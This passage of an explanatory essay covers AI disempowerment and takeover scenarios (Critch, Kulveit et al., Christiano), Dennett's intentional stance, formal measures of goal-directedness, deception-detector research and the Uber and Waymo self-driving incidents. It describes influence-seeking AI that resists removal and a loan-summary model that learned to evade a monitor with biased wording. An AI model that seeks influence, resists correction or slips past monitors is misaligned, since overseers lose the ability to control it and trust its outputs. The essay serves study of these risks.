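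Critch recommends both that developers give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and that governments reduce the pressure to compete. He applies the same reasoning to a "flash war" between two countries that deter each other with threats of annihilation. In one version, computers retaliate automatically. In the other, officers have public instructions to retaliate whenever the computers report an attack. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions. Keeping people in charge of the weapons therefore helps only if they are free to doubt the computers' reports, as the officers in 1980 were.

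### People who are no longer needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people in order to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. If most of its revenue came from companies run by AI, it would have much less reason to, and strikes would have little effect.

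The process would happen through ordinary decisions. An employer replaces staff with AI because it is cheaper, a ministry lets AI draft its rules because it is faster, and people spend their evenings with AI companions because they enjoy it. None of them intends for people to lose influence. Each change makes the others more likely. In the 2025 ICML version of their paper, Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn alter the economy, and that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

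Their remedies include measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening human influence. These would be easiest to introduce early, while governments still depend on the people who would demand them.

Two papers supply some of the missing steps. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will face competition from teams of people and AI assistants before they face fully autonomous AI. If these teams win business through efficiency but their work stops reflecting their human members' values, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar drift in government, in which automated systems allocate resources to whatever attracts attention, officials start to see human deliberation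 as an expensive delay and cut it, and people lose the skills they would need to object.

Each step of that last argument sounds reasonable, which makes it easy to be too confident in the conclusion. If each of five steps had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole argument would have only about a 33% chance of holding. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that a catastrophe does not require hostility or an intention to harm, but they insist that every step needs its own argument. They note that people who delegate a great deal may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Disempowerment, as they define it, begins to threaten humanity's future only when people have permanently lost every realistic way to regain control.

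### Whether the agents come back

These stories involve many agents, although none is a villain. Companies pursue profit, states pursue security, and Critch's automated companies negotiate, plan and fortify their factories. Critch accepts this, and says that one could blame either the combined behaviour of many agents or the competitive pressure on them, since the two explanations conflict no more than chemistry and biology do. He claims that no single agent need be the main cause, which is much weaker than claiming that no agent need exist.

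Critics have asked why well-designed AI managers would let the oxygen run out. Shareholders need oxygen too, so a system that truly served them would warn the board and try to negotiate a treaty with its competitors. If the systems pursue only production, the story is a version of the paperclip argument with many machines instead of one. The structural explanation requires systems that serve their owners but still fail to reach an agreement. This could happen if consulting the board took time and every board, afraid of losing ground, told its system to act without asking. Fishing fleets have depleted fisheries in much the same way, though every captain wanted there to be fish the following year. But states did agree to protect the ozone layer, so failure is not certain, and AI systems might be better negotiators than people.

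The second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* does involve agents. He argues that training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would score well, because being useful is a good way to gain influence while people are still in control. They would stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. He writes that the key difference from a normal accident is that such a failure would leave behind sophisticated systems that still seek influence and that people probably cannot remove.

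In the discussion of Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its wording misled people into thinking that no robot armies would seize control, and cited a Vox article as an example. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps within about a year, but he thought the decisive failure would come earlier, when people lost the ability to correct the course. Shulman doubted that the gradual stage would last. He argued that people would use AI systems to repair the damage if the systems were still fairly trustworthy, and would soon lose nearly everything if they were not. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said repair might fail because, once AI systems do almost all the work, almost everyone doing anything, counting the AI systems themselves, will oppose reversing the changes.

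Kulveit and colleagues' account depends least on AI systems having aims of their own, because people could lose influence even to obedient software. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares their account with three routes to disempowerment that Bales described in 2024. AI systems might dominate people, make them less able to get what they want, or come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Only domination clearly requires machines to exercise power on purpose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI, as a tenant can have a warm flat without running the power station. But the tenant is secure only if someone is accountable when the heating fails.

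Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the opposite complaint, that gradual accounts leave out too many agents. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the process but none that would slow it, and that the society they describe moves towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Real people organise, strike and vote, and they act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause withdrawals that make it fail. In the same way, the belief that powerful AI is coming could cause social upheaval before the AI arrives.

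This is a serious gap in a theory about the whole of society, though resistance would not necessarily make people safer, since a violent conflict over AI could also be a disaster. The criticism applies less to Christiano and Critch, because both include resistance in their stories. Christiano expects popular movements for reform and governments that actually slow down. In one of Critch's versions, people ask their governments to close the automated companies, but the governments find that they could do so only through civil war. Neither shows that resistance would fail. It presumably has a better chance if it starts early, while factories still need workers and a strike can stop them.

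A market can even behave like an agent when someone tries to block it. If a law banned automated managers, companies might automate engineering first and reach the same result, just as the malevolent waterworks system turned to the pumps when its valve jammed. Critch offers a rough definition under which such a process would count as an agent, but he prefers not to use it because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth. Another reason for caution about the label is practical, since a government can threaten or bargain with a company but not with competitive pressure, which it can reduce only by changing the rules under which companies compete.

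## When it is justified to treat a machine as an agent

Daniel Dennett argued that people are justified in treating a machine as an agent when this helps them predict what it will do. Critch likewise asked whether it is useful to treat markets as agents. Dennett did not require people to find out first whether the machine is conscious, whereas Searle did.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

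In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. A player who knew the program could do this by following its instructions one by one. Dennett called this the *design stance*. It assumes that every part works as designed, and people rely on it whenever they set an alarm clock.

In principle the opponent could instead trace the electricity through the circuits, using only the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This *physical stance* is hopeless for predicting a chess move because there are too many variables, but the opponent can easily use it to predict that a flooded computer will not make a move.

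Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, that is, from how they were built to work. An opponent's best hope was to ask which move would be most rational for the computer, given its goals, the rules of chess and the information it had. This might include facts about the opponent, such as a weakness for swapping knights for bishops. Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. He wrote that a player can always refuse to adopt it toward the computer "and accept its checkmates".

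| Stance | What it assumes | A prediction about the chess computer | What can make the prediction fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The laws of nature hold | It will not reply, because nobody has plugged it in | A mistake about the machine's physical state |
| Design | Every part works as its designer meant | It will make the move that its program computes | A broken part |
| Intentional | It chooses the best move for its goals, given its information | It will not take the knight, because it would then lose a rook | A broken part or a flaw in the program |

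The stances are compatible. The same person can use the intentional stance to play against the computer, the design stance to improve its program and the physical stance to repair it.

### What a breakdown does to talk of goals

Dennett held that people can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance, unless a designer built the machine to fail. The owner of an alarm clock can predict from its design when it will ring, but not what it will do if someone pumps it full of liquid helium. Attributing intentions to a machine is therefore least useful when it malfunctions. Asking what the waterworks controller wanted when its sensor stuck will not help an engineer predict when the next sensor will stick.

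Goals can still explain what a system does after a fault, because the intentional stance allows for the system being misinformed. If a stuck sensor misled a waterworks system that cared about the town, the stance would correctly predict that the system would shut the valve. The engineer would need the physical stance only to explain the sensor's fault.

Suppose a flaw in its program makes a chess computer always blunder in one kind of endgame, though it otherwise plays well. Its opponent will first assume that it plays rationally, then expect less of it after a few blunders, and eventually just predict them from the pattern. Dennett thought people treat each other the same way. They assume that a new acquaintance is rational, and when a prediction fails, they first suppose that he did not hear or did not know something. They stop trying to predict him from his reasons only in extreme cases,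 and then look for regularities in how he responds.

### Whether there is more to having beliefs

In 1971 Dennett claimed only that people can predict some systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, whether or not the systems really have any. In *True Believers* (1981), he made the bolder claim that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. He then took up several objections, including one about the lectern he was speaking from.

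The intentional stance has to provide predictions that people could not easily get without it. One could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by saying that it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. The prediction comes true every time, but Dennett replied that the story adds nothing, because people already knew that the lectern would not move and chose its beliefs to fit. Treating the waterworks controller with the stuck sensor as an agent is unjustified for the same reason.

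A thermostat is a harder case, because it responds to its surroundings. We can predict that it will turn off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. Dennett granted it a few very thin beliefs, but pointed out that they are hardly about heat, because the same device with different attachments could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

Engineers could give the thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition would make the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms, and would make its internal states more clearly about temperature. Dennett's test is based only on behaviour, but a system needs a complicated internal organisation to do well on it.

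In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes that talk of goals is worthwhile only when it unites facts that an account of the mechanism would leave unconnected. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different things it senses, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly those actions. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A simple thermostat does not meet the condition, because a single mechanism explains everything it does.

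The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a deeper objection. Suppose Martians were such good physicists that they could predict every human movement from the motion of particles. They would not need the intentional stance, which might suggest that people have beliefs only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett answered that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he phoned in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also saw him as an agent, they would not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. The stance's success is therefore an objective fact, even though observers choose whether to adopt it.

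The same answer applies to Worden's 2026 claim that electronics gives a complete account of what happens inside a language model. A complete account of the circuits could still leave out a pattern that would help people predict the model's behaviour. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a pattern exists.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare two descriptions of a system. A *device* follows rules that link inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best available step towards it. Each description gives some probability to the moves that an observer has seen. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

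P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)].

In a simplified case, a robot can move in four directions, and an observer sees it make ten moves, each the best step towards a charging point. If the robot is seeking that goal but occasionally slips, each of these moves has a probability of 0.9, and the whole sequence has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35. If it moves at random, the probability of the sequence is 0.25^10, or about one in a million. The observed moves are therefore 3.6^10, or about 366,000, times more likely if the robot is an agent than if it moves at random. This is strong evidence, but an observer who initially thought that only one robot in a million was an agent would still put the chance that this one is at only about 27%.

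A random device is also a weak rival to the description of the robot as an agent. Suppose instead that the robot replays a fixed list of moves that a programmer worked out in advance, with the same rate of slips. Each observed move again has a probability of 0.9, so the ten moves do not favour either description.

Blocking the robot's path can distinguish between seeking the charging point and replaying a list of moves. A robot that seeks the charging point will go round the obstacle, while one that replays a list will keep driving into it. If a slip is equally likely to go in any of the three wrong directions, the list model assigns a probability of about 0.03 to each departure from the list. The model that treats the robot as a goal-seeking agent assigns 0.9 to each step of a sensible detour, so three detour steps that depart from the list favour the agent model by nearly 20,000 to 1.

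Dennett had used a similar test against psychologists who hoped to describe animals only in terms of stimuli and bodily movements. In his example, a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose, and someone then moves the bar an inch farther away. Dennett expected the mouse to take a fifth step, whereas a law about movements would predict that it takes four steps and jabs its nose into empty air.

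Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent had one of the balloons as its goal. Each device reacted only to the square in front of it and its own last move, but even these limited inputs allow more than 200 trillion different sets of rules.

| What the triangle did | Result |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device, by hundreds of millions to 1 |
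| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device, almost certainly |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, by about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough | Agent, by about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device, with a probability of 92% |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of a goal than the perfect journey to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was much harder to reach by accident. But the result also depends on what the observer assumes about agents. In another run, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards the green one. It was overwhelmingly more likely to be an agent than a device under a model in which agents sometimes change their goals, but more likely to be a device if they never do. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

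This approach also explains why the thermostat is a borderline case. Its description as a device, "start heating if it is too cold", is about as simple as its description as an agent, "keep the room near the set temperature". But even a purely reactive mechanism can be easier to understand as an agent. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a neural network that can play well by reacting to the board without looking ahead. Describing that network as a device would mean listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, while saying that it wants to win at Go takes only a few words.

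### A score for goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score systems by degree instead of sorting them into two categories. Their score, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

A goal alone does not determine what a system will do, because an agent may pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success the system could achieve. For each level, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the model assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) For a single choice, this means giving each option d a probability proportional to

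exp(β × U(d)),

where U(d) is how well the option serves the goal on average. If β is zero, the model chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. The researchers pick the β that best predicts the system's real choices. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to those choices, minus the same average for random guessing.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and walks towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also predicts that it will do so 80% of the time, and the score is

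0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always walks towards the cheese gets the highest possible score, 0.69, and a mouse that chooses at random gets zero.

A mouse that always walks away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative in the model. Likewise, a system that always harmed people would score as high on human welfare as one that always helped them. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance.

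With that sign, the score can distinguish malevolence from indifference at the waterworks. Suppose river water is cheap on half of days and expensive on the others. The malevolent system cuts off the town every day, and its score for the town's welfare is −0.69. The indifferent system cuts off the town only on the expensive days. Its score is zero, because a system that wanted to help or harm the town would make the same choice every day, and this one does not. But if river water were always expensive, both systems would cut off the town every day and score −0.69, so the score can distinguish them only when it is measured across situations in which they act differently.

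MacDermott and colleagues tried their method on programs that had to cross a small windy grid without falling off a cliff. As they made a program's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the target area, although the program still played perfectly, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of having aimed at it. But when they used an algorithm to search for the goal that best fitted the program's behaviour, the score stayed high. The program always went to the nearest part of the target, so its behaviour fitted the goal of reaching only that part.

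A low score is not evidence that a system is safe, because the system may be pursuing something nobody thought to measure. Researchers also need to run other behaviours in the same environment for comparison, which is easy in a grid world and much harder in a city or a financial market.

### Whether anyone can measure a goal objectively

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a general version of the lectern example. They consider any system that takes in signals and produces actions. A system may be described as having a certain goal and set of beliefs if its behaviour would give it the best chance of achieving that goal in the world it supposedly believes in. They prove that for every system whose behaviour involves no randomness, there is a goal and an imagined world for which no other behaviour would do as well. For example, one can always suppose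 that the system believes it will lose all hope of success if it does anything else.

By this standard even the controller with the stuck sensor is an agent, because it can be described as believing that it must shut the valve at every high reading or fail for ever. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such descriptions will rarely, if ever, help anyone understand a real system. But they call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour alone, and say that methods such as that of Orseau and colleagues would have to overcome it.

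Both methods have a way round the problem. Orseau and colleagues can give less weight to complicated goals, but the observer then has to choose how to measure simplicity. MacDermott and colleagues limit goals to certain features of the world, which the observer has to choose beforehand.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes from problems of this kind that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Swapping the cheese for bread would rule out some of these possibilities, but there would always be finer distinctions to test. Goals are even harder to identify when there are two mice, because one that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing its rival or may have a poor sense of smell. Working out which requires reasoning about what each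 mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They argue that very different weights can serve the same goal. The experiment is fairly weak evidence about other methods, because the program was given only the weights and not the networks' activity. The researchers who found persona features in misaligned language models studied activity.

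Dennett had already accepted part of Rajcic and Søgaard's argument in 1981. He wrote that two rival interpretations of a person might work equally well, and that when people deceive themselves there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. But he still thought that how well each interpretation predicts behaviour is an objective fact. Similarly, once observers have agreed on the candidate goals and the situations, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this score describes how well a model fits a system, not something the system contains, but for many purposes that is enough. Someone who wants to know whether a robot will go round a barrier does not need to know whether it wants to reach the charging point or to have a full battery. The distinction matters only when the two goals would lead to different behaviour, for instance if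 somebody offers the robot a fresh battery where it stands.

Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to place AI systems in realistic simulations and observe their behaviour under different constraints, such as how persistent they are, without first deciding what the systems want. They acknowledge that people may later use AI in ways that today's simulations do not resemble.

### From familiar situations to a catastrophe

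In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), Rohin Shah accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people mean by an agent, but he doesn't think it can support a claim that AI is dangerous. People may find that they can reliably predict a system by treating it as an agent, but none of the situations they have observed involved human extinction. Shah asks why they should expect the method to keep working when the prediction is that the system "causes human extinction". Calling the system an agent doesn't answer this if it means only that treating the system as one has predicted its behavior so far.

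Shah's earlier essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates the gap with two programs that play noughts and crosses. The first finds the best move by searching through the possible continuations, and the second looks up each move in a large table. They play identical games, so the intentional stance is equally good for predicting both. But if someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses, the first will still play perfectly, while the second will lose to almost anyone. Similarly, the CoinRun program seemed to want the coin until experimenters moved it.

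The essay also separates two things people may mean when they say that a system pursues a goal. They may mean that they know too little about the system to model it better, or that the goal accurately predicts its behaviour even in new situations. Only the second meaning supports a prediction that the system would resist being switched off. The essay suggests that some arguments about risk may shift from the first meaning to the second, and so treat ignorance of how a machine works as a reason to be confident that it will seek power.

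In reply to Shah's comment, jbkjr said one could also require the predictions to hold in unfamiliar situations. To expect this of a particular system, people would need further assumptions about how it works and what its training favours. Shah agreed. Dennett made a similar point about psychology in 1971, when he compared an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals to "a loan of intelligence", which scientists have to repay by finding the mechanism behind it.

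Shah argues that accurate predictions in familiar situations do not show that a system would cause a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, good behaviour in those situations does not show that it wouldn't. Testers can get better evidence by trying situations that are new but harmless, such as a blocked path, although nobody can safely test the catastrophe itself.

### Why language models are a hard case

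An observer who uses the intentional stance needs to know something about a system's goals to infer its beliefs, and vice versa. In Dennett's example, a man standing under a tree probably believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. Observers can usually assume that people want to be comfortable, and they can assume that a chess computer aims to win and has the current board position. They can't safely make such assumptions about a language model's goals or beliefs.

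Smith, Chughtai and Nanda encountered this problem at Google DeepMind and describe it in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025). To test a lie detector for AI, researchers need examples in which a model is definitely deceiving someone and examples in which it is definitely honest. Smith and colleagues argue, for three reasons, that they do not yet have enough reliable examples.

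Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. This might have been a plan to conceal its reasons, or only a habit of writing more harshly about some nationalities. They think the habit is more likely, because the training was so narrow, but they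 would want to investigate further.

Role-play causes a similar uncertainty. Researchers often get a model to lie by putting it in a fictional scenario that encourages lying, but the model may then be following instructions without meaning to mislead anyone. A prompt can also seem to change what a model believes. If the model then contradicts something it said in another conversation, it may be honest both times. Smith and colleagues conclude that a model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, and that there may be no single right answer about what they are.

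Researchers who study AI models have a great advantage over people who study animals, because they can run the same model repeatedly in situations that differ by a single detail, such as what the model has reason to think the user knows. But they have to choose carefully what to measure. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would reveal little, since any system with fixed habits is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. A score for an effect of the text, such as whether a program passes its tests, would be more informative. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that avoids mistaking a lack of skill for a failure to pursue a goal. It first measures what a model can do, then checks how much of that ability the model uses on a given task.

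Writers in 2025 and 2026 draw different conclusions from these difficulties. Worden denies that language models believe or prefer anything. McGregor and colleagues leave open whether a thermostat or a language model is a true agent and ask only in what sense it behaves like one. Rajcic and Søgaard reject the idea that a goal must be something inside the model, but they accept measures of goal-directedness as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

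Dennett's test can justify treating a model as an agent in one use but not in another. Suppose a model repairing a program tries a second approach when its first fails, and a third when someone blocks the second. Assuming that its goal is to repair the program predicts its behaviour better than any short list of rules would. The same model might agree with whatever each user says about politics. That rule would predict its answers well enough, and there would be no need to suppose that it wants to persuade anyone.

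## Self-driving vehicles

A self-driving car repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect what is around it. Software labels each object as a vehicle, a cyclist, a pedestrian or something unknown, and predicts where it will go. A planner then gives each possible manoeuvre penalty points for danger, delay and discomfort, and typically picks the one with the lowest total. Suppose the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, and the chance of one is 2% if the car drives on and 0.1% if it brakes. Driving on scores 20 points and braking scores 1 point plus, say, 3 for the delay, so the car brakes. But the planner relies entirely on the earlier steps' predictions, so if they wrongly put the chance of a collision at zero, driving on scores no penalty points and the car doesn't brake.

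### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

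| Seconds before impact | How the system labelled the woman | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
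| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car was travelling at 44 mph and was more than 100 metres away at the first detection. Hard braking could have stopped it in about 30 metres.

The system predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. After each change it had no record of the woman's movement, and it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If a label lasted, the system also used the goal it assigned to objects of that kind. It assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow the lane, so it predicted that she would move along the road while she was crossing it.

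The system never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Even the right label might not have helped immediately, because the system assigned no goal to pedestrians outside crosswalks. It could predict their paths only from their movements, and only while it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. It then held back from braking for one second, a pause Uber called action suppression and had built in because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her that the pause had begun. After the pause, the system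 was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash. It would not, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would have hit her at under 20 mph if it had braked at the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it registered the emergency, assuming the brakes took full effect immediately.

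Volvo had fitted the car with its own automatic emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because both used radars on the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the crash in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

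The operator was supposed to be the main safeguard. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

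The operator had already completed the route 73 times with the system driving. People who supervise a machine that rarely needs them tend to stop watching, an effect called automation complacency. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised this danger, had supervised its operators ineffectively and had poor procedures for assessing risk. It also listed as contributing factors Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement.

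### The crash from three stances

Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances give different predictions about this car. From the physical stance, it was an object moving at 19 metres per second, about 22 metres from a woman, when the system registered the emergency. By the laws of motion, it would hit her unless it slowed, and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed more than 25 metres to stop. Predicting from this stance whether the brakes would come on would mean following the current through every circuit.

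The crash was predictable from the design stance, because someone who knew the rules for labels, path histories and action suppression could have worked out from the sequence of labels that the car would not brake in time. The system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip, but the crash was still a malfunction because the harm came from the way the mechanism worked. Dennett thought that malfunctions were predictable only from the physical stance, but he had broken parts in mind.

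An observer who took the intentional stance would assume that the car was trying to complete its route without hitting anyone and had detected something ahead, and would wrongly predict that it would slow down. The observer could rescue the stance by supposing that the car had false beliefs, for example that the object was a vehicle keeping to the next lane. That works until 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the system predicted a bicycle in the car's path. An agent trying not to hit a cyclist would then brake as hard as it could. To explain why the car did not, the observer has to add a belief that the danger might be a false alarm, which would be unlikely to occur to anyone who hadn't read Uber's rules. This added belief fits the car's behaviour but, like the beliefs of Dennett's lectern, doesn't help the observer predict anything new.

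The system never represented a pedestrian whose interests it could weigh, so saying that the car "did not care about her" gets the cause wrong. That phrase implies that the system recognised a person and gave her no weight, as an indifferent machine would. In the example of collision penalties, raising the penalty from 1,000 points to a million changes nothing if the predicted chance of a collision is zero.

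Uber's repairs point to the same cause. The company made the system keep an object's path history when its label changed, and it removed action suppression. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software, which also contained other changes. Uber reported that the software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the time of the crash and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it.

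In the last 1.2 seconds, the system predicted a collision with a bicycle but followed a rule that delayed its response. The charge of indifference is more plausible here, but the system did not weigh a cyclist's safety against a smooth ride. Uber's engineers had done so beforehand, when they accepted a one-second delay to avoid false alarms and relied on the operator to cover the risk, so any indifference or recklessness was theirs or the company's.

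### A fleet that stopped together

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but the requests piled up, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

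In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights until about 5 pm, when requests rose far above normal. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more under the regulator's definition, which covers cars that cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo said some of these stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

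In its account of a March 2026 city hearing, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, though it apparently counted each stop as a separate car. It also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles in at least 63 instances. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

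Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Still, the shared software made every car depend on the same kind of help at the same time. Suppose 800 human drivers reach traffic lights that have lost power, and each independently has a 1% chance of freezing. About eight will freeze, and more than 20 will freeze in fewer than one outage in 10,000. If instead 800 cars run identical software that has a 1% chance of meeting a situation it cannot handle in any given outage, then no car freezes in 99 outages out of 100, and all 800 freeze in the remaining one. The average is still eight per outage, but the identical cars are much more likely to bring a district to a standstill.

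The cars also relied on the same pool of remote workers. Suppose the workers can answer 1,200 requests an hour, and each of 800 cars makes one request per hour of driving. Hardly any car has to wait. If an outage doubles each car's requests to two per hour of driving, the queue grows until 200 cars are standing still, each for about ten minutes. The queue then stops growing because the 600 cars still moving make 1,200 requests an hour, which the workers can answer.

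Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. Like some of the safety devices Perrow described, they became a cause of failure in conditions nobody had planned for. Stalled robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent.

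Shared software also lets a company fix every car at once. Waymo says it can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there make fewer requests, and that a sudden rise in requests alerts its staff. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, says the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't easily judge how much backup it needs.

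State regulators questioned Waymo about the stall and later allowed it to expand. San Diego's transit agency had objected to the expansion, citing the San Francisco blackout. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) replies that the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. The commission asked for more detail on how Waymo protects riders during disruptions and then approved its passenger safety plan, but did not rule on the company's conduct during the blackout.

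### Where talk of intention helps

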